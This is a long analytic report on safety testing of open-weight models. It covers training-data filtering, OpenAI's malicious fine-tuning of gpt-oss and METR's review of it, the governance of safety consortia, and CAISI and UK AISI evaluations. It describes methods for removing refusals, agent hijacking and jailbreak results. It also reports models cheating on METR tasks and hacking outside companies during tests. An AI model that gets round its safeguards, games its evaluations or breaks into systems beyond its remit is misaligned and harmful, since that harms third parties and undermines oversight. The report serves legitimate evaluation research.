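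Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of technical terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The rest went to a small classifier, which judged from the whole text whether a document was dangerous or ordinary biology. Because the classifier had to process so few documents, it used only 0.83% as much computation as the training itself. A cruder version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document that contains two or more of the terms.

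The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on all the data. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover topics related to biological weapons. A model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored about the same as chance on that version, and they showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

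The team then tampered with the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of papers that the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still had far less knowledge of the filtered topics than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, even when the team fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text.

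Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the abstracts defeated every defence the researchers tried. This weakness could add little risk where one easily found paper holds the answer, and more if a model could extract a working method from many papers that the attacker couldn't understand.

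The resistance to fine-tuning has limits too. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and the researchers concede that a determined attacker could run it for longer. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than computing time. Creating the WMDP collections cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. Their models were also small and weaker than other open models of their size, and testing against any set of attacks cannot rule out a more effective one. Casper made a stronger claim in the announcement by the University of Oxford (2025), a partner in the study, saying that the filtered model had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts.

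The collaboration has a lot to recommend it. O'Brien, at EleutherAI, led the filtering and training, while Casper, at UK AISI, led the attacks, so the builder and the attacker had different employers. Sharing credit for the paper might have tempted them to go easy on the filter, but they prominently reported its failures and an unsuccessful attempt to train a model on false biology. They released the models and the code but held back the documents they had filtered out. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the processors EleutherAI used to develop the filters, and a British public computing cluster ran the tampering experiments. A company might not have paid for this research, since any competitor can copy the method for free.

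O'Brien later wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he thought his work had demonstrated the risks and called for action, but that he could have made the point more clearly. He also worried that well-meant safety research can do more harm than good.

### Who pays and who can block a decision

CoSAI publishes its rules in the most detail. OASIS Open, a nonprofit standards body, hosts it and provides its rules. CoSAI began in July 2024 with Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal as its leading sponsors, and Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among the other founding members. A year later it had more than 45 partner organisations. Its four working groups cover the software supply chain, cyber defence, security risk management and AI agents. None of them is responsible for stopping a model from helping its own user do harm.

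Anyone may contribute to CoSAI's documents without paying, but sponsors dominate its board. Under OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022), each sponsor may appoint one voting member, regardless of how much it pays, and a few experts can join them. OASIS Open's *Join an Open Project* lists ordinary dues from $1,300 a year for universities and some public bodies and trade associations to $31,500 for companies with at least 2,000 employees. Premier sponsors pay $70,000.

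Larger sponsors have an advantage on the technical committee, which approves CoSAI's work before it reaches the board. Premier and founding sponsors each choose a member, whereas CoSAI (2024) limits people from outside the sponsors to one seat per working group. Small sponsors could also face higher fees. In October 2024, OASIS directors discussed abolishing the $2,600 rate for companies with fewer than ten employees, which would have raised their fee to $6,300. Some worried about the effect on small organisations, and board members asked for more financial data, according to OASIS Open's *OASIS Board of Directors Special Meeting Minutes* (2024).

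A minority of companies can block a formal specification, but no single company can. OASIS Open's *Special Majority* requires at least two thirds of the voting members to vote yes and no more than a quarter to vote no. On a board of 20, that means at least 14 in favour and no more than five against, so six companies can stop a specification that the other 14 want. Ordinary guidance needs a majority of the technical committee and then the board's consensus, although somebody can ask for a vote. The founders also have lasting influence over a project's subject matter, because later boards may clarify or narrow its binding scope but can't widen it.

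OpenSSF's biggest members, called premier members, appoint their own representatives to the governing board, while general members elect theirs. The board oversees the budget and, under OpenSSF's charter, meets in private unless it decides otherwise. The council that looks after technical projects generally meets in public. CoSAI is more open, at least formally, because OASIS rules require it to publish each meeting's outcome and keep its technical discussions in public archives.

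ROOST began with $27 million or $28 million, depending on the account, from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others. It later gave a figure of $28.5 million that included in-kind gifts. Its first chair, Clint Smith, was also chief legal officer of Discord, one of the platforms ROOST's tools are meant for. ROOST has since appointed a formal board. Mozilla and Columbia paid for the Columbia meeting themselves.

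The argument for such bodies is that rivals will accept standards and tools from them that they wouldn't accept from one another. Microsoft has little reason to depend on a signing system that Google controls, but it can help write an open specification that neither company can withdraw. OpenSSF credits contributors from Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Nvidia, among others. Open licences also build trust, because anyone can inspect the software and keep using it if a sponsor leaves. Small companies get tools they couldn't afford to build themselves.

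Critics can reply that a body of this kind ends up following its largest members, and Google's record gives that view some support. Google published a security framework in 2023 and then spent a year assembling CoSAI, according to its *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. One Google employee co-chairs CoSAI's board, another leads the model-signing project at OpenSSF, and the company helps to fund ROOST. This doesn't make the products bad, since signing protects users of Meta's and Mistral's models just as well as users of Google's. The influence is more likely to show in the choice of projects. Signatures and moderation software are useful and cost the sponsors little, whereas a shared rule on when developers should withhold a model could prevent a sponsor from releasing one.

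In 2023, Partnership on AI recommended against openly releasing the most capable models, which went against the strategy of Meta, one of its founders. But the advice suited other founders, which kept their best models closed, so it is only weak evidence of independence. Adopting a rule that most of a body's main funders disliked would be stronger evidence, and neither CoSAI's guidance nor OpenSSF's signing tool required that.

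## August 2025: OpenAI lets outside evaluators review an open release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible, to find out how much a skilled attacker could get from it. It asked two evaluators, METR and SecureBio, and one academic to criticise the method, and acted on half of their recommendations. The reviewers had no say over the release, and the early results METR read came from a different model.

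### The delay and the release

OpenAI had planned to release the model in mid-July. Days before, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch again to allow more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him saying that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research, wrote that this model "can't be deprecated", meaning retired, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

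OpenAI had not released the weights of a language model since GPT-2 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). The larger of the new models has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre processor. The smaller one needs about 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. Both use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Developers of open models had mostly estimated harm by reporting how often the published model refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead used a tampering evaluation with an unusually large budget. They call their method "malicious fine-tuning".

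OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. The first stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

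The team then trained the model separately for biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to search the web while answering specialist questions and to find mistakes in laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments). For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles. Wallace and colleagues described the procedure only in outline and kept the tampered models private.

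The team judged the results against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had placed o3, one of its closed models, below that level, but in July 2025 it began treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The comparison with o3 therefore indicated roughly how dangerous a tampered gpt-oss would be in absolute terms. A second comparison, with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), addressed marginal risk, which is the risk gpt-oss would add beyond that of open models already available.

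### The biology results

The team ran four main tests of biological skill. The expert marks come from people with doctorates and laboratory experience.

| Test | Expert mark | Tampered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA: find the error in a published protocol | 54% | below | below | slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench: the same for unpublished protocols | 36.4% | below | below | clearly above all three |
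| Tacit knowledge: things known mainly to practitioners | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual | between the two marks | one point above | level with Kimi |
| Long answers on the stages of making a biological threat | about 20% | above | below | level with all three |

The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long-answer questions because it refused them all, so testing only that version would have missed the ability. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. On average, the tampered model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with web search.

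OpenAI's two publications differ slightly on tacit knowledge, but the difference hardly matters here. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the release, ranks o3 first. Wallace and colleagues, who tested a near-final version, put the tampered model one point ahead and warn that the numbers aren't exactly comparable.

A more serious asymmetry in the comparison with rivals is that OpenAI tampered with its own model but not with DeepSeek's, Moonshot's or Alibaba's, and gave its own model better tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the rivals. Because gpt-oss led by only a little despite these advantages, the finding of a small marginal risk is more believable. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because their training sets were small and they didn't try restoring the documents on hazardous biology that OpenAI had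 filtered out.

They did examine the filtering indirectly, by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. OpenAI had halved the amount of some biology-related training data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, yet the two performed about equally well in biology. This is only weak evidence against filtering, since a model can still learn plenty from the remaining data. Casper and colleagues add that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered, which makes such results hard to compare.

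### The hacking results

Training for cyberattacks achieved very little. In capture-the-flag puzzles, a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the professional-level puzzles, the tampered gpt-oss scored three percentage points below o3. OpenAI also set up five simulated networks that take several combined steps to attack, and no model completed any of the attacks unaided. OpenAI reports in the model card that hints didn't help either, but Wallace and colleagues imply that they sometimes did.

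An attacker can also try repeatedly. To estimate how much repeated tries help, the team fitted a curve of the form P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where P(k) is the chance of at least one success in k tries, p is the chance of success on a single try, and α measures how independent the tries are. If p is 10% and every try is independent (α = 1), the chance that at least one of twelve tries succeeds is 72%. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes and α is 0.5, the chance falls to 31%. For gpt-oss, the fitted curve reached 75% on the professional puzzles after 367 tries. Someone searching public code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably attract attention long before then.

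In most of its failures, the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches. These faults have little to do with hacking, and developers of AI agents are already trying to fix them, so this part of the reassurance was unlikely to last long.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded from the tests that even the tampered model didn't reach High in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, and their findings contributed to the decision to release the model. They also warned that small increases could add up over successive releases, and thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

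### What the reviewers saw

The third reviewer was Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who studies how well AI agents can hack. According to METR (2025), OpenAI first sent the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The preliminary results and transcripts were for o4-mini, which OpenAI had given the same kind of malicious training. The reviewers could then question the paper's authors in a session that OpenAI says lasted one hour.

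OpenAI required each recommendation to concern catastrophic risk, to improve the tests or the effort to bring out dangerous abilities, and to be something OpenAI could do within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A three-month laboratory trial with novices, for example, would have been out of scope. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited suggestions for safeguards. METR made one, which OpenAI didn't adopt.

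OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss after receiving the comments. METR later relied mainly on the published paper to check how OpenAI had responded to its advice. Its review therefore supports the design of the tests much more than it supports the scores.

The threat model also had a gap, because OpenAI didn't ask METR to consider actors with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. An open model could realistically become more dangerous this way, even if the start-up meant no harm.

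### What OpenAI did with the advice

The three reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked urgent. METR submitted 17 of the 22. OpenAI counts 9 of those as adopted, while METR's table adds up to 8. The figure of 12 urgent recommendations also appears to be too high, because METR marked 6 as urgent and the other two reviewers made only 5 recommendations between them, for a maximum of 11. By METR's count, OpenAI fully carried out 5 of METR's 6 urgent recommendations and only 3 of its other 11.

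Some of the advice improved the work. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI found that an earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, so it switched them all to a corrected version. OpenAI also added training on faulty protocols, introduced TroubleshootingBench, and separated the questions a model refused from those it couldn't answer.

OpenAI lists three urgent recommendations that it turned down and gives its reasons:

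- One reviewer or more wanted every test to let the model generate several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this in places and expected little from doing it everywhere.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same signal.
- The third proposed measuring what an open model adds for somebody who already uses closed ones and needs help only where they refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which are harmless substitutes for dangerous ones.

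OpenAI's last reply is unsatisfying because the dangerous questions an attacker would ask are the ones closed models are most likely to refuse. The reply shows that OpenAI's tests couldn't measure this contribution, which could still be large.

ProtocolQA had unusual weight in the decision because it was the only one of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests on which o3 hadn't already passed the expert mark. METR therefore asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" covering test results, threats and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. METR marked the recommendation as only partly addressed. Without the thresholds, outsiders can confirm that gpt-oss scored below o3 but can't tell how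 close either model was to High.

### Could the reviewers have stopped it?

METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, and a group inside OpenAI made the final judgement on the tests. A reviewer that strongly disagreed could have complained privately or tried to complain publicly, but METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before it could publish its account of the review.

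METR published that account on 23 October, eleven weeks after the release. OpenAI asked for one substantive cut. In discussing the thresholds, METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft, and OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. METR removed the comparison, disclosed that it had done so, and said that its conclusions hadn't changed. Readers still lost some evidence about the thresholds, the issue on which METR was least satisfied.

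OpenAI asked outsiders to find weaknesses while it could still fix them, published the advice it had rejected, and let METR publish criticism, so it would be unfair to say the review was only for show. But OpenAI also chose the reviewers, set the scope, ran most of the tests and wanted to release the model.

### Reading a method and running a test

METR reviewed OpenAI's method, so it could notice a missing test, weak training data or an unexplained threshold. But it couldn't find out whether OpenAI had made a coding error or given up too early unless it ran the experiment itself.

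SecureBio commented on the method and also tested the tampered gpt-oss with question sets, longer tasks in biological design, challenges for AI agents, and attempts by its own staff to get harmful help from the model. It found the model generally stronger than DeepSeek R1-0528 but less reliable and thorough than o3.

That finding alone would have suggested that gpt-oss advanced what open models could do. But Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished, and OpenAI compared them itself and found them competitive with the tampered gpt-oss. So the most direct evidence for OpenAI's answer on marginal risk in biology came from tests it ran alone. The answer may well be right, and others could check part of it because the new models were public. But the rival releases had changed the baseline partway through the assessment and made OpenAI's own release easier to justify.

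### Four evaluators

METR is a nonprofit best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. It has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It therefore has no fee to lose if a company dislikes a result, but it can still lose access. METR discloses at the top of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a closed model, that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report.

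SecureBio is also a nonprofit, with a much narrower speciality. It had access to OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filters for biological content switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, while SecureBio kept control of its own methods. SecureBio also aims to follow the AI Evaluator Forum's guidelines for transparent, independent assessments.

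Apollo Research, which began in 2023 with charitable funding, checks models for deception and "scheming", in which a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. It took no part in the gpt-oss review, but its work is relevant to open models because a model that misleads its user is dangerous even when nobody has tampered with it.

Irregular is a cybersecurity company that sells tests to developers. It announced $80 million of investment in September 2025. A company like this can afford elaborate simulated networks and specialist staff, but it may lose customers if developers dislike its findings.

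Funding therefore affects these organisations differently, but they have much the same need for access before release. Proposals from early 2026 would change who pays auditors, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave some evaluators closer access inside their companies.

### Testing once the weights are public

After an open-weight release, an evaluator can download the model without signing anything. It can fine-tune the model, examine its internals, spend a year on the work and publish whatever it finds. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 and needed OpenAI to turn off the filters. With an open-weight model, it could have set its own timetable and would have had no external filters to deal with.

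SecureBio used this freedom to compare models in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which tested 52 open and closed models from ten developers. One part of the test contains dangerous requests that models should refuse, at least when they come from the general public, and another contains 144 harmless biology prompts that models should answer. Refusal rates on the dangerous requests differed by more than 90 percentage points between the most and least cautious models. For open models, these results cover only what an ordinary user gets by default.

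Measurements of ability are more informative about the worst case. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. In November 2025 it ran Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot, through a commercial host and estimated that length at roughly an hour. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a closed model released the same month, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. The closed model was probably well ahead, but such wide ranges make the size of the gap uncertain. METR didn't modify Kimi to make it more dangerous, so its estimate isn't a worst case.

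The measure has become harder to interpret as models improve. In June 2026 METR tested the closed GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated on the tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider estimates as long as the second reliable. Open models that reach this level will be hard to measure for the same reasons.

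Evaluators who don't need the developer's permission also don't get its money or staff. They can run a basic tampering test cheaply, as the *Deep Ignorance* attack showed, but reproducing OpenAI's test would be much harder. OpenAI's test assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, and Wallace and colleagues used the company's private training software. If a nonprofit spends a tenth as much and finds nothing alarming, a better-funded attacker might still succeed.

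Money can't give independent teams access to a model before its release, and a finding made after release can itself be dangerous. If an independent team had found in September 2025 that a cheap method made gpt-oss much better at planning biological attacks, publishing the method would have helped attackers use it on copies already downloaded.

### When the tester makes the mistake

Running dangerous tests can itself cause harm. In August 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company during a cybersecurity test by Irregular. Meta said Irregular had misconfigured the test and accidentally given the model internet access (Reuters, 2026). According to a source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and it changed the other company's internal systems. Meta said it was investigating and would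 publish more once it had established the facts (Ticong, 2026, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*).

Willison (2026) notes that Irregular had also run a test in May 2026 in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies, and that it was involved in similar incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude models hacked three organisations in the Anthropic cases and that OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. When several leading developers rely on the same small company for testing, a mistake in its procedures can affect all of them, and the company is harder to replace quickly.

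Irregular's error shows that an evaluator's independence doesn't guarantee its technical competence. It isn't a reason for companies to test alone, since the developers had containment failures too. METR's review of gpt-oss carried no comparable danger, because METR was reading documents. Anyone who runs a tampering evaluation for cyberattacks has to contain a model whose refusals they have deliberately removed. If the model is downloaded, no developer can watch the traffic and cut off access if it escapes the test.

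## September 2025 to August 2026: the US and UK institutes test Chinese open models

From September 2025, the US and UK governments published their own tests of open-weight models. CAISI, the renamed American institute, evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. UK AISI measured how far two Chinese models trailed the best closed models at hacking. The two institutes also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their estimates of the capability gap ranged from about four to eight months. Neither institute published a tampering evaluation of these models. American officials presented CAISI's results as evidence that the United States was ahead of China.

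### What the new names changed

Britain renamed its institute first. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute will focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change. But his written statement to Parliament ten days later, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), was clearer about open models than the founding paper had been, saying that the institute would test models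 from any country, "open or closed".

The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the change and warned that the defence partnership signalled a turn toward using advanced AI in the military and security services, where the technology's vulnerabilities could threaten national security.

The American renaming changed more. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI, and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) says the center would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It would also assess "adversary AI systems", track the adoption of foreign models,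 look for hidden malicious behaviour in them, and guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) interprets the change as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competitiveness.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study advanced Chinese models and publish its evaluations, including evaluations of how much the models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points. Such an instruction influences which results the public sees, though it doesn't make the tests wrong.

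### DeepSeek, September 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). It compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking.

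CAISI also tested how vulnerable the models were to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on advanced American models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

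A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These results are most useful to an honest business choosing a model. A company that lets an agent read its customers' emails should care a great deal about hijacking. The jailbreak result is less informative about a skilled attacker, who can download R1-0528 and remove the refusals anyway.

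CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one dataset, only 5% of V3.1's answers in English and 12% in Chinese contained such narratives, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The open-source developer Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a political hit piece and objected that nobody had found backdoors, spyware or stolen data. But NIST did not allege any of these in its key findings, which cover hijacking, jailbreaks and censorship. Hartford's complaint about the politics was stronger, because Lutnick's conclusion went well beyond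 the test results.

Lutnick's comparison also mixed open models with closed ones. CAISI later published scores on eight benchmarks for two open models, the American gpt-oss and the Chinese DeepSeek V3.1. DeepSeek's model did better on six, covering software engineering, science, general knowledge and mathematics, and gpt-oss did better on the two hacking benchmarks. A hospital that needs to run a model on its own machines can't use GPT-5, and of these two open models, DeepSeek's was often ahead.

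The finding on cost was probably the easiest to dispute. CAISI reported that the American model GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, even though DeepSeek advertised low prices. CAISI counted the full cost of finishing a task, including retries, which is fairer than comparing prices per token. But an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC pointed out that CAISI had used the prices of hosted services, while DeepSeek's users can run the model themselves, and that DeepSeek had since cut its prices by more than half. Self-hosting also costs money, so it could have made V3.1 cheaper or more expensive depending on how heavily somebody used it.

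### Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published a short evaluation five weeks later. CAISI judged the model the most capable from China so far, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, against V3.1's 36.7%, but both scored 40% on Cybench, another hacking benchmark. GPT-5 scored well above them on both benchmarks.

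CAISI asked politically sensitive questions in four languages. Kimi agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A tester who worked only in English would have missed most of the censorship. Kimi's early uptake was low, however, with less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in its own.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the combined score

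CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May, much sooner after the model's release than in its earlier evaluations. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the best American models and roughly level with GPT-5, while DeepSeek's own results had implied a lag of about two months. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, and knowing how CAISI combines them makes another part easier to judge.

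A plain average of nine benchmarks would depend on how many easy ones it happened to include. CAISI instead uses a form of item response theory, a method from exam research that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability p that the model solves the task is

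p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When the model's ability equals the difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is 1 higher than the difficulty and falls to 27% if it is 1 lower. A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. The models don't all have to take the same tests, because models that took several tests connect the results of the rest. CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

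CAISI then converts ability into points on a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, a 93% chance. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 has a 61% chance.

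The difference usually looks smaller on a whole benchmark, partly because a benchmark also contains tasks that are trivial or hopeless for both models. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of CAISI's hacking puzzles and V4 Pro an estimated 32%, a fivefold difference in the odds of success.

CAISI estimates the lag in months by plotting models' ability against release date and finding when American models reached the Chinese model's level.

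The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which is only roughly true for V4 Pro. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro's overall score therefore depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gives each of its five subject areas the same weight and divides it equally among the benchmarks in that area. Abstract reasoning and hacking had one current benchmark each, and PortBench was one of two in software engineering, so these three benchmarks make up half the total weight (20% + 20% + 10%) of the nine V4 Pro took. CAISI uses the same three to illustrate V4 Pro's weakness, and DeepSeek's report includes none of them.

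That doesn't mean CAISI rigged the result. It had committed to the benchmarks in advance, whereas DeepSeek could choose which scores to publish. CAISI also ran the model on its own rented processors and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the result. Still, the gap in mathematics is probably much smaller than eight months.

### Can outsiders trust a private benchmark?

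PortBench is private, and ARC-AGI-2, the abstract reasoning test, is "semi-private", meaning that a few outside parties may have seen its tasks. Keeping tasks secret is useful because models may learn the answers to published questions in training, which makes high scores on public tests hard to interpret. If DeepSeek tuned V4 Pro to well-known benchmarks, that would explain its weaker results on unpublished tasks, but the model could also be weaker at the skills those tasks require.

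The disadvantage is that nobody outside can check whether the tasks are fair or the marking is right. In May 2026 CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, but the July report had only a short paragraph on it.

Private tasks may also leak when CAISI tests American models. It reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so the tasks pass through other organisations' machines, whereas it runs the open models on servers it controls. There is no sign that anybody has trained on the tasks, but doing so would favour the American models and make the gap look larger.

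CAISI's later cost comparison partly addresses the criticism. In May 2026, CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI published this result even though it favoured the Chinese model. But the comparison again used developers' listed prices, which leave out the cost of self-hosting.

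### GLM-5.2, July 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In hacking it was closer to the frontier, about level with Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

That makes the overall lag about six months, down from eight for V4 Pro. But the July calculation left out abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, so some of the improvement may come from the change in tests.

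The results on safeguards were mixed:

- GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. Yet it never refused to develop working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) when CAISI presented this as an ordinary task for an agent.
- It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models.
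- None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models and less well than American closed ones.

CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with the companies' external filters on, and tested GLM-5.2 with no added filter. This reflects what a person gets by paying for access to Claude or by running GLM-5.2 at home. It is weak evidence of whether Anthropic trained its model to refuse better than Z.ai did, because Claude's results also depend on the filters.

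### The UK's measurement of the gap

Also in July 2026, UK AISI gave its first public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in two ways.

It gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. Eighteen tasks suit a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with ten years or more in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5.

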